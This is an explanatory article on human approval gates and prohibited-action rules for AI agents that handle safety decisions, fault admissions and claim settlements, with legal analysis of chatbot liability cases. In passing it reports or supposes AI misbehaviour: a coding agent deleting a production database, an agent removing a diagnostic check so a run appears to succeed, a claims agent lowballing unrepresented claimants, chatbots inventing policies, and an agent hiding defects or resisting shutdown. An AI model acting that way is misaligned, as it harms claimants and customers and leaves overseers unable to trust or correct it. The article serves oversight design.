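# Human approval and prohibited-action rules for AI agents in safety decisions, liability admissions and claim settlements

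## What are approval gates and prohibited-action rules?

An approval gate is a point at which an AI agent's proposed action waits until an authorised person approves or rejects it. A prohibited-action rule bars an agent from an action even if someone asks for it. Companies use AI agents to collect evidence after accidents, losses and complaints, and to draft the documents that follow. These limits let a company hand over that work while people still decide whether something is safe, whether to admit fault, and whether to pay, reduce or refuse a claim. Insurers and fleet operators applied both kinds of limit to their own staff long before they used AI agents.

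### AI agents and tool calls

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans steps and carries them out through other software. According to the Singapore government's guidance for companies, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), there is no agreed definition, but most agents plan, choose and act with some independence over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual mechanism as a loop in which the model receives information about the current state, selects an action, carries it out through a tool, observes the result and revises its plan.

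The model only produces output such as text. To do anything else, the agent issues a tool call, a structured request that other software executes, such as a request to fetch a van's maintenance record, send a letter to a given address or pay a set amount on a claim. An agent's tools therefore limit what it can do. *Human in the loop by design*, a guide by the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers for companies that build or deploy agents, gives the example of an agent that has a tool for drafting emails but none for sending them. Whatever its instructions, that agent has no direct way to send an email. Limits are harder to set for an agent that operates a computer through its screen and keyboard because, as IMDA points out, it can do whatever a person at that computer could do.

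### Preparing a decision and taking it

Most of the work on a claim comes before any decision. The U.S. Department of Labor (2002) described the sequence in a letter about overtime pay for claims handlers, called adjusters in the United States. The adjuster interviews witnesses and doctors, inspects the damage, reviews photographs and prepares an estimate. The adjuster then determines whether the policy covers the loss, who is liable and what the claim is worth, and tries to negotiate a settlement. An agent can take over much of the early work. Sean Eldridge, chief executive of the insurance-technology company Crosstie, told a panel run by the trade journal Carrier Management that much of an adjuster's job is still reading documents, chasing information and recording what happened.

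The German insurer Allianz has built Project Nemo around this division. The system, described in Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, handles Australian claims of up to AUD 500 for food that spoils in a power cut. It uses seven agents. One plans the work, another watches over data security, and others check the customer's cover, look for a storm that matches the claim, search for signs of fraud and calculate the payout. The last writes a summary for a person, who makes the payment decision. The whole process takes less than five minutes. Because the person sees a payout that has already been calculated, how much they really decide depends on how closely they check the claim.

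Software can do more than prepare a claim for a person to decide. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that software in the group's German pet insurance business processed 49.7% of claims from start to finish in 2025, while human experts received the cases where the system was uncertain. In Australia, potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. Each company chooses where preparation ends for each type of claim, except where the law requires a person to decide.

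### The three kinds of decision

A safety decision is a decision to allow people to be exposed to a hazard, or a decision that a hazard has ended. Under this definition, returning a vehicle to service is a safety decision, but taking it off the road is not, because that exposes nobody to the hazard. A company can reasonably give an agent more freedom to take vehicles off the road than to return them to service.

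A liability admission is a statement that a person or company is at fault or legally responsible for a loss. A claim settlement is an agreement or decision that sets what is paid on a claim and usually closes the claim. An adverse decision refuses, reduces or delays what the claimant asked for. It needs its own rule because permission to pay claims does not imply permission to refuse them.

Safety decisions, liability admissions and claim settlements can all look like clerical work in software. A safety decision may be a change in one database field, from "held" to "available". An admission can be the second line of a polite email, in which the agent apologises that the driver braked too late. A bank transfer marked "full and final payment" may settle a claim. A company that wants people to make these decisions has to find the tool calls that would carry them out, because a general instruction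 to "leave decisions to staff" does not identify those calls.

### Two kinds of limit

An agent may perform an action behind an approval gate once a person approves it, but it may not perform a prohibited action even with approval. For example, the agent can issue a payment after a manager approves it. If admitting fault is prohibited and a manager decides to do so, the manager or the company's lawyer writes and sends the letter.

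The cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand recommend both kinds of limit in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They want companies to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval, and also to write explicit "do-not-do" rules backed by hard constraints. They say system designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. An agent that made this decision itself could exempt its own actions. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A claim for spoiled food fits that advice much better than an injury claim does.

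One of IMDA's case studies combines approval gates with prohibited actions. Dayos, a Singapore software company, scored every type of request to its internal IT helpdesk on how bad a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, alone, and a sample is audited every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before anything runs. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos expects to reconsider some of these prohibitions as safeguards improve, but an engineer cannot waive them in the meantime.

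Some other arrangements resemble approval gates. Zhou and colleagues distinguish approval before an action from review after it, when a person inspects what the agent has done. Review can catch a wrong entry in a file, but it comes too late to stop a letter that the other driver has already read. Zhou and colleagues also describe escalation, in which the agent runs freely until a risk signal appears and then stops for a person. IMDA's example is a payment above a set amount, which will be familiar to claims departments.

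### Limits on people before AI

Settlement authority is the largest amount a person may agree to pay on one claim without a superior's consent. In the Labor Department's 2002 letter, adjusters' authority ranged from $3,000 to more than $50,000. For settlements above their limits, they made a recommendation to a supervisor, who usually approved it. According to *Adjuster authority in insurance claims*, on the legal blog Property Insurance Coverage Law, insurers tend to keep these limits confidential but write them into claims manuals, with separate limits for field adjusters, desk adjusters, supervisors and directors.

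*Robinson-Smith v. Government Employees Insurance Company* (Henderson, 2010), a case over overtime pay, describes the limits that GEICO, a large American car insurer, placed on two grades of damage adjuster. The lower grade could generally settle for up to $10,000 and the higher for up to $15,000, and either could recommend a larger sum to a supervisor. Neither could decide whether GEICO was liable, or deny liability, whatever the amount, because those tasks belonged to a liability adjuster. Damage adjusters therefore faced an approval gate for settlements above their limit and a prohibition on deciding or denying liability. Supervisors also initialled every estimate, but only after GEICO had paid the claim, so that check was a review rather than an approval gate.

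Public bodies publish their ladders more readily. The California Courts' *Settlement Authority Request* (2023), a form for workplace injury claims, has three levels:

- up to $10,000, the outside firm that administers the claims may settle
- from $10,001 to $100,000, the member court decides
- above $100,000, the decision goes to four members of an advisory committee together with the programme's administrator.

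The form lets an approver at the court grant the request, refuse it and set other terms, or pass a disagreement up to the panel. The total new money in the request determines the approval level, which makes it harder to get a large settlement through by splitting it into smaller amounts.

Software already enforced such limits on people. Oracle's Siebel insurance program checks an employee's payment limit when the employee submits a payment, according to *Administering Adjusters' Financial Limits* (2018). Outside insurance, many finance departments require two signatures on large payments so that no employee can move the money alone.

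In technical work, who may do a task often depends on qualifications rather than rank. J. J. Keller's compliance guide *Qualifications* explains that an American trucking company may use anyone it considers competent for most repairs, but federal rules set qualifications for people who carry out annual inspections or work on brakes. A senior manager with a large spending limit still cannot do a brake inspection without the required qualifications.

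A rule for drivers of United States government fleet vehicles would suit an evidence-gathering agent almost word for word. eCFR's *Accidents and Claims*, part of the federal regulations, requires a driver who has an accident to record the details on a standard form, take witnesses' names and addresses and, where possible, have them complete statements. The driver must not make any statement about responsibility, except to a supervisor or a government investigator. The rule, which dates from 1986, therefore limits what the driver can tell the other side without limiting what the driver can report internally.

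### The delivery van

Suppose a delivery company's van hits a car. The other driver claims $18,400: $6,400 for repairs and $12,000 for an injury. The company handles and pays claims of up to $25,000 itself. For larger claims, its insurer must consent to any settlement.

Insurers call such an amount a self-insured retention. Under an ordinary deductible, the insurer controls the handling of a claim from the first dollar, whereas under a retention the company handles the claim, at least at first. The company's duties often include investigating the claim and notifying the insurer properly, according to a paper by CLM (2014) for a transport-industry conference. In *Walsh Construction Company v. Zurich American Insurance Company*, Judge Najam (2017) quoted a typical clause from a policy with a $500,000 retention. The policyholder had "the right and obligation to settle" claims within that amount,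 but needed the insurer's written permission to settle a larger one. This is why a delivery company may have claims staff, and an agent to help them, even though it is not an insurer.

The agent collects the dashcam video, vehicle data, driver's statement, maintenance records and repair estimates into an evidence file for the people who decide. The maintenance records show an overdue brake inspection, which is relevant to whether the van should stay on the road, whether the company was at fault, and what the claim is worth. The overdue inspection does not establish that the brakes were faulty. The statement "the van failed to stop because of its brakes" is therefore a conclusion about cause rather than a fact from the records, and in a letter to the other driver it could amount to an admission.

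A claims handler at the company may approve up to $10,000 per claim, and a manager up to $25,000. The $18,400 claim therefore needs the manager's approval, and would need the insurer's only if it rose above $25,000. The company applies the limit to the whole claim, so the handler cannot approve the $6,400 for repairs separately and leave the injury for later. If the company follows IMDA's rule of thumb that nobody should give an agent wider permissions than they hold themselves, the handler also cannot use the agent's settings to get around the limit.

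Who decides about the van is less clear from the law alone. The federal brake rule covers only commercial motor vehicles, a category that depends partly on weight rating, as J. J. Keller's *Brake inspector* (2025) sets out, and a light delivery van may fall outside it. The company in the example requires a qualified person's sign-off anyway. Its rules for the agent are these:

| Decision | The agent may do alone | The agent may do after approval | The agent may never do |
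|---|---|---|---|
| Does the van stay on the road? | Report the overdue brake inspection and keep the van off the delivery schedule until a person decides | Book the inspection and any repairs, once the fleet manager agrees | Record the brakes as safe or return the van to service |
| Was the company at fault? | Collect the video, vehicle data and statements, and note where they conflict | Send the other driver an acknowledgement or a request for documents, once the handler has read it | Tell anyone outside the company who was at fault |
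| Should the company pay the $18,400? | Compare repair estimates and draft a recommendation | Issue the payment, or send the letter that reduces or refuses the claim, once the manager has decided | Approve its own proposal, change anyone's settlement authority, or agree to a settlement above $25,000 |

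## Why should people keep these decisions?

People give at least six arguments for leaving safety decisions, liability admissions and claim settlements to humans, and some of them don't depend on how good AI agents are today. If an agent became more accurate than the claims handler or manager it would replace, some of the arguments would become much weaker while others would barely change. Several of the latter, however, support something other than having a person approve every case.

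### Error and unpredictability

The simplest argument for people keeping these decisions is that agents make mistakes, such as misreading a repair estimate or attaching a maintenance record to the wrong van. This argument largely depends on how accurate agents are now. If an agent makes fewer and smaller mistakes than the human handler, giving the decision to the handler adds mistakes.

The size of mistakes matters as well as their number. Suppose a handler gets 5 claims in 100 wrong, by $1,000 each, while an agent gets only 1 in 100 wrong, but by $10,000. Averaged over all claims, the agent's mistakes cost $100 per claim and the handler's cost $50. Requiring human approval for payments above a set amount handles this problem fairly well, because it can stop the largest errors without affecting other payments.

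Unpredictability is harder to deal with. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), which summarises discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, describes cases in which everyone involved puts the relevant safeguards in place and the agent still causes harm in an unexpected way. One example is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database.

Making agents more capable does not necessarily solve this problem. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the run finish by removing a diagnostic check, but that would hide the problem the scientists needed to know about. If the objective is wrong, an agent that predicts consequences better may just find more effective shortcuts. Similarly, a claims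 agent rewarded for closing files could learn that making low offers to people without lawyers closes files quickly. A good score on past claims would not rule this out, especially if the past settlements were also too low.

### How consistent are people?

The case against human decisions starts from a fair comparison between people and digital algorithms. Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, a law article about public agencies, that neither is perfect, so the question is which will work better. Claims departments do not perform especially well in that comparison.

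The best-known evidence comes from *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), a book about unwanted variation in professional judgement. Executives at an insurance company wrote detailed descriptions of five representative cases for underwriters, who set premiums, and five for claims adjusters. Each employee judged two or three cases independently, without knowing that the study was about variation. The researchers then paired employees who had judged the same case and calculated the difference between their figures as a percentage of the pair's average.

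Most of the insurance company's executives had expected two employees judging the same case to differ by 10% or less. The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters. A 55% difference means, for example, that one underwriter sets a premium of $9,500 and another sets $16,700 for the same risk.

The adjusters estimated what a claim would eventually cost. Some accounts, including strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), describe their figures as payouts, which the audit did not measure. The estimates still matter to claimants because, according to the book, an early estimate gives the adjuster an implicit goal in the negotiation. If two adjusters differed by 43% around an average of $18,400, the amount claimed in the delivery van example, one would estimate about $14,400 and the other about $22,400, and which of them handles the claim may depend on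 who is free that day.

The audit measured only how much the adjusters disagreed, so we can't use it to judge which of them was right. They also worked from written descriptions, whereas in a real claim they could have called a witness. But the result does not look like a fluke, because an earlier article, also called *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), reported average differences of 48% and 60% at two unnamed financial firms. Employees with five or more years in the job disagreed about as much as everyone else. The article also reports that in several hundred comparisons over 60 years, algorithms were more accurate than professionals about half the time and roughly tied with them in the rest.

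Kahneman and colleagues attribute the algorithms' advantage mainly to consistency, because a formula always gives the same output for the same input. AI agents do not automatically have this advantage. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the 2021 book, criticises it for treating machine-learning systems as if they were as free of noise as rules written by a programmer. IMDA also describes language models' planning inside agents as non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can lead to different results. A company can measure this variation by giving its agent the same file fifty times, which is easier than auditing staff, who would recognise the file.

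Human approval is hard to reconcile with this evidence. The variation between people returns if approvers freely change the agent's figures, and approvers add little if they nearly always accept them. A person who overrules a more accurate agent will, on average, make the result worse unless that person has information the agent lacks.

Approval also takes time. A manager may need only ten minutes to review the $18,400 claim, but the claimant waits eight days if the manager takes that long to get to the file. An injured driver who cannot work may have rent to pay in the meantime, and may accept a low offer just to end the wait. Any case for human approval has to account for this harm, which falls on people who had no say in which decisions the company requires a person to approve.

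### One mistake across thousands of claims

An agent's consistency can also do damage when the agent repeats the same error. Kahneman and colleagues give the example of a bathroom scale that reads exactly four pounds too low every time, so its readings have no noise but are always wrong.

Suppose 20 handlers each decide 500 claims a year. If one of them misreads an exclusion in the policy, the mistake can affect at most 500 claims. If a single agent decides all 10,000 claims and misreads the same exclusion, the mistake can affect every claim the exclusion applies to. An agent with a 1% error rate would still make fewer mistakes than handlers with a 4% error rate, 100 against 400. But those 100 mistakes might all affect people with the same kind of injury, and there would be no colleague deciding similar claims differently who might question them. Sunstein (2022) warns in *Governing by Algorithm?*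 that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination already present in their inputs, although he also thinks properly built algorithms could reduce it.

However, once a company finds a mistake that an agent has repeated, it can correct the agent once and reopen all the affected claims. It would struggle to do the same for 400 unrelated mistakes by 20 people.

The argument therefore weakens as accuracy improves, but some of it remains. It is also a poor reason to make a person approve every claim, because an approver who sees one plausible refusal at a time may never notice the pattern that an analyst might find by comparing a month of refusals by type of injury.

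### Facts missing from the file

An AI agent can only take into account what it has access to. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that employees learn much of what matters to an organisation through training, conversation and unwritten knowledge. An agent lacks this background, so someone has to write it down.

In the delivery van example, the agent finds a brake inspection listed as overdue. The fleet manager may know that the mechanic inspects vans on Fridays and enters the results on Mondays, so the inspection may have happened. Or the manager may have heard another driver complain about a soft brake pedal. The first fact makes the van seem safer and the second makes it seem less safe, but the agent could not learn either one by reading the maintenance records more accurately.

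This argument depends on who has the information, and companies can change that by giving agents more access. An agent could, for example, message the mechanic with a question. The argument also does not favour every human approver. A manager in another city who reads only the agent's summary knows less about the van than the agent does.

Irrelevant things also affect people's decisions. Kahneman and colleagues mention mood, the weather and the time since the last meal. They still recommend that managers keep the authority to override an algorithm in clear-cut cases, for example when new information undermines a loan approval. They also thought algorithms were less useful for decisions that depend on negotiation, which would include many injury claims. But they were writing in 2016, mostly about simple formulas, and that point is weaker for an agent that can hold a conversation.

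### Someone to answer for the decision

When a person makes a decision, others can question, discipline or sue them afterwards. DeBardeleben argues that this also affects the decision itself, because a human operator knows that a bad choice may damage their future, while an agent has no job or professional licence to lose. Engineers can retrain an agent or switch it off, but that does not give it a personal stake when it acts. DeBardeleben accepts that many AI systems will outperform many people, but the argument does not depend on how accurate agents are.

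DeBardeleben argues that companies need controls in place before an agent acts, even though a claimant can sue them afterwards. IMDA notes that people and companies remain accountable for their actions whether or not they use AI, and DeBardeleben agrees that liability gives companies a reason to take care. Without those controls, though, DeBardeleben considers liability mainly "a postmortem fact". DeBardeleben proposes that the process that suggests an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it.

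The objection still removes part of the argument, because a claimant has the same right to sue the company whether or not an employee approved the refusal. Requiring an employee's approval means that someone has a reason to take care before the decision and can explain it afterwards. But that same reason can make a handler slow to pay valid claims, if the handler expects more trouble for paying too much than for paying too little.

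Baum and colleagues consider an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve each item, there would be little point in having the agent. They propose that she set its rules and limits in advance, and when it must stop and consult her, then inspect the results and revise the rules. She must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

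Under this approach, someone must be accountable for the agent's actions but need not approve each one. That seems right for routine payments, where a claims director can explain and defend the rule. It works less well when a company refuses an injury claim. The director can explain the rule about conflicting evidence, but perhaps not why the company disbelieved a particular claimant's account. The approach still allows the director to require that the agent stop before every such refusal so that a person can decide.

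A future agent might itself care about penalties, which would weaken the accountability argument. DeBardeleben doubts that caring about penalties would make agents safer, since a system with a strong interest in surviving might hide its defects or resist being switched off.

### The moral crumple zone

Putting a person in charge can also create false accountability. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for situations in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

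One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full during the accident and misled them. They shut off emergency pumps that were supplying cooling water, and news reports blamed human error.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the Volvo's built-in automatic braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Investigators also cited Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. Prosecutors charged the backup driver with negligent homicide. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and was sentenced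 to three years of supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

The driver was partly to blame, since video showed her looking down shortly before the crash. But Elish questions the job itself, because people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine they have been watching for hours. She does not think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. For example, when the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer.

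A claims manager could easily end up in the backup driver's position. A manager who receives 120 proposals from an agent in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, and will be the named approver if one proves wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against adding people to a process merely to absorb liability. Adding more approval steps can also reduce control. The paper warns that if an agent asks for approval too often, people may start to approve without proper checks.

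The usual reply is that a company must give people the means to carry out the responsibilities it assigns them. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that accountable people need both real discretion and a reason to fear punishment, and that people in a moral crumple zone have the fear without the discretion. British law on self-driving cars follows a similar principle. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains that the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, and that control can return to that person with adequate time or warning.

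A claims approver likewise needs enough time to read the file, access to the original evidence as well as the agent's summary, and the power to refuse without repercussions. If an approver has never rejected a proposal, or got into trouble for rejecting one, the company should check whether these conditions are met. They remain necessary as the agent becomes more accurate, but they may be harder to maintain. When nearly every proposal is right, the company has less reason to pay for careful reading, and the approver needs more confidence to refuse.

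### Being heard by a person

A claimant may want a person to listen even if the result would be the same. Someone whose injury claim fails may want to give their account to a handler who can respond and, if persuaded, change the decision. More accurate decisions do not satisfy that interest. That interest also fits Baum and colleagues' view that answerability is a relation between people, in which one owes reasons to another.

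This interest varies in strength. A customer claiming for spoiled food probably just wants the money. Some claimants may also prefer consistency to sympathy, and Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein doubt that customers would be pleased to learn how much depends on which employee handles their case.

The claimant does not necessarily need a person to make the first decision. The company could let the agent refuse a claim and offer an appeal to a handler who can reverse it. But then the claimant has to appeal, and people who are ill or unsure of their rights may not. This is a good reason to involve the handler before a refusal goes out. At either stage, an employee who can only read out the agent's reasons is not enough.

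### What can the company undo?

DeBardeleben argues that trust in an agent should depend on what it can change and how hard the change is to undo. A company can use this principle to decide where to put its checks, but the principle does not show that a person must carry them out. If an agent were better than a mechanic at judging brakes, the risk of a permanent injury would be a reason to rely on the agent's judgment.

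It is hard to show that the agent is better. Suppose 1 van in 1,000 has dangerous brakes. An agent that called every van safe would be right 99.9% of the time and would miss every dangerous one. Before relying on an agent's overall accuracy, a company needs evidence of how it handles the rare dangerous cases, and collecting enough of them may take years. Meanwhile, if the company keeps a van off the road for another day, it loses some deliveries, which is much less serious than an irreversible injury.

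Admitting liability is partly a choice. Even if an agent is right that the company's driver braked too late, the company might still have good reasons to let its lawyer or insurer decide what to tell the other driver. If the agent sends a letter admitting fault, the company can send a second letter to correct it, but the other driver can still show the first one to a lawyer, whatever its legal weight.

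Payment mistakes are usually the easiest of the three kinds to correct. A company that pays $200 too much can ask for it back or absorb the loss, and one that pays too little can send the rest later. The claimant is in a weaker position, because a settlement may have closed the claim and a late payment does not undo months of hardship. Human review is therefore more valuable for refusals and final settlements of injury claims than for small payments, where review makes the claimant wait and the company can afford an occasional mistake.

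## What happens when an agent admits fault or makes an offer?

Suppose the delivery company's agent can send emails without restriction, and it writes to the other driver: "This was our fault, we will pay $18,400." The email may oblige the company to pay, serve as evidence against it in court, or cause it to lose some of its insurance cover. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, the company can withdraw the offer before the driver accepts it, but the driver can still show a court the sentence about fault.

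### Does the company have to pay?

The email creates a binding settlement only if it forms part of a contract. In the United States and England, a contract generally needs an offer, an acceptance and something of value from each side. In a settlement, the driver usually gives up the claim in return for the money. If the driver had written "I will settle for $18,400", the agent's email may accept that offer and form the contract. If the driver had only sent in bills, the email is more like an offer, and the manager can withdraw it until the driver accepts.

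A contract also binds the company only if whoever made it had authority to commit the company. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces the usual American definitions of authority, from an influential summary of the case law. Employees have actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the employer has communicated, that the employer wants them to take the action. They have apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes they can act for the employer and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning something the employer said or did.

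A claims handler with a limit of $10,000 has no actual authority to agree to $18,400, but may well have apparent authority. In *Zager v. Gubernick*, a Pennsylvania case from 1965, the court said an insurer would have to honour its adjuster's settlement even if it had set him a limit, because the claimants did not know about the limit. In a New Mexico case, however, the adjuster had told the claimant's lawyer that he could only pass proposals on to the insurer, so the lawyer could not rely on apparent authority.

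Nobody acquires apparent authority just by claiming to have it. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, requires some representation or action by the employer. A company that connects an AI agent to its claims mailbox and lets it sign as "Claims Department" has probably met that requirement.

Judges developed these rules for people, however. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, calls the term "electronic agent" oxymoronic because an agent in that field is a person. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* nevertheless applies apparent authority to customer-service chatbots, based on what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do. The other approach is to treat the software as a tool and its messages as the company's own.

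American legislation on electronic contracts takes the second approach. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract with each other, or with a person, even if nobody at the company reviewed what the software did. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which under the commentary includes acts done through an electronic agent.

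The Act therefore defeats the argument that no human meant to make the deal. Ordinary contract law still governs other questions, such as whether the email was an offer and what its terms were. The delivery company could argue that it never intended to make unapproved offers, since it had programmed the agent to wait for the manager. But the driver could not see that rule, just as the claimants in Pennsylvania could not see the adjuster's limit, and I expect a court would find the driver's argument stronger.

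An offer that is obviously a mistake is treated differently. The Act gives individuals a special right to undo some errors they make while dealing with a company's software, but a company whose own software makes the error normally has to rely on the general law of mistake. If the agent had offered $184,000 on a claim for $18,400, the driver should have realised that something was wrong, whereas an offer of exactly the amount claimed would not raise any suspicion.

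A manager who learns of an unauthorised settlement and goes along with it can also make it binding, which lawyers call ratification. If the manager reads the email and pays the $6,400 for repairs without objecting, the driver could argue that the company has accepted the whole deal.

Lawyers have a stricter professional rule. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.2(a), on which most states base their rules, requires a lawyer to follow the client's decision about whether to settle. The client can give permission in advance, but a lawyer who lets an AI agent negotiate still needs that permission. Courts differ on what happens if the lawyer settles without it. In 1991, the Georgia Court of Appeals said a lawyer had apparent authority to agree to a $6,000 settlement, which his client called far too low, because nobody had told the other side about his limits. But Pennsylvania's Supreme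 Court held in *Reutzel v. Douglas* (2005) that a lawyer needs the client's express authority to settle.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot, did not depend on authority or contract. Jake Moffatt, who brought the small claim in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 in total and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund.

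Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and he saw no difference between information from a chatbot and from a static page. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the linked page, because customers had no reason to know which part of the website was accurate.

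Rivers found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care but had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot's answer. Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between the fares. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal generally hears small claims of up to C$5,000, and its decisions do not bind courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it used or supply the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared company might present a stronger defence.

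The case also differs from the van example. Moffatt bought tickets because of a false statement about an existing refund policy. To make the same argument, the other driver would need to have lost something by relying on the email, perhaps by paying for a hire car or missing the deadline to sue. If the email completed a settlement contract, the driver would not have to show such a loss.

### Later decisions

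A German court reached a similar result in 2026, as DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains. A beauty-treatment company's chatbot had falsely described the company's two managing directors, who are doctors, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its source texts contained no such claim. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot as a technical means of communicating with customers and found that the company had enough control over it. As evidence, the judges noted that the company had stopped the false answers after a complaint by adding a new instruction and a keyword filter. They allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

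Unlike the Hamm case, which concerned misleading advertising, a Chinese case concerned a chatbot's promise to pay. A user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court rejected the claim in December 2025. It held that the chatbot was not a legal person and could not make a binding promise, that its promise did not express the developer's intention, and that Liang could not reasonably have relied on it. Sixth Tone reported that the developer had not authorised the system to express intentions on the company's behalf.

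This decision would help the delivery company less than it first seems, because Liang was using a general chatbot that carried prominent warnings about accuracy and that the developer had not deployed to handle compensation claims. The other driver receives an email from the claims department about an open claim, for an amount the driver had asked for. The driver therefore has much more reason to believe that the email expresses the company's intention.

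In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for AI harms. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that no English authority decides whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a legal person. But a business may be liable if it presents a chatbot as communicating for it. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* adds that a court would probably treat statements by a chatbot on a business's website as the business's own. To assess negligence, the taskforce would look more at decisions about the chatbot's design, testing and deployment than at the false statement itself.

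DLA Piper found no similar American decision as of June 2026. But California's AB 316, a 2025 law, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Utah's consumer-protection director, Katie Hass, similarly said in KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* that "the chatbot did it" would not excuse deceptive practices.

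Some companies disown what their software wrote. When a support bot at the coding company Cursor invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device, a co-founder corrected it on Reddit, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a small British business whose chatbot gave a customer an 80% discount. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. An injured driver with a written offer of $18,400 has more reason to find a lawyer than the customers in these cases did.

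### The email as evidence

Even if the driver never accepts the offer, the words "this was our fault" can help the driver in a lawsuit. American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the hearing and offered to prove what it says. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for an opposing party's statements. The exception covers statements the party made or adopted, statements by someone the party authorised to speak on the subject, and statements its agent or employee made during that relationship on a matter within its scope.

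The driver could therefore probably use the email if a claims handler had written it. In an old ruling, the Arkansas Supreme Court reasoned similarly that an adjuster with the power to settle claims can also make admissions against the insurer.

How the rule applies to an AI agent is less clear, because the Federal Rules define a statement as something a person asserts. A judge could treat the email as the company's statement, made using software. A judge could also extend the word "agent" to include the software, or decide that machine output is not a statement and so cannot be hearsay. The driver has a good chance of getting the email admitted under any of these readings, but what the driver must prove may depend on the reading. If the email is offered as the company's own statement, the driver does not have to prove that the speaker knew the facts. If the driver instead offers it as a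 machine's analysis of the crash, the company can ask for evidence that the analysis is reliable. A proposed Rule 707, which US rule-makers published for comment in August 2025, would apply the reliability standard for expert witnesses to some evidence of this kind.

Human approval would remove much of this uncertainty, to the driver's advantage, because a manager who reads the email and releases it has adopted it for the company. Approval may stop a careless admission, but if the manager is careless too, the company is worse off than if the agent had sent the email alone. This is a good reason to prohibit agents from sending admissions, even with approval, and to have a person write any that the company decides to make.

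The email would not prove fault conclusively. The company could show that the agent had only seen an overdue brake inspection and that a mechanic later found the brakes in good order. A jury might accept this explanation, but the company would have to spend time and money presenting it. The agent's internal notes could also be used in court. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* describes a March 2026 ruling in which the Delaware Court of Chancery drew on a chief executive's ChatGPT records.

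Under Rule 408, a party generally cannot use an offer to compromise, or statements made during settlement negotiations, to prove or disprove a disputed claim or its amount. Without this protection, companies would be afraid to make offers. However, a court may admit the same material for another purpose, such as showing that a witness is biased.

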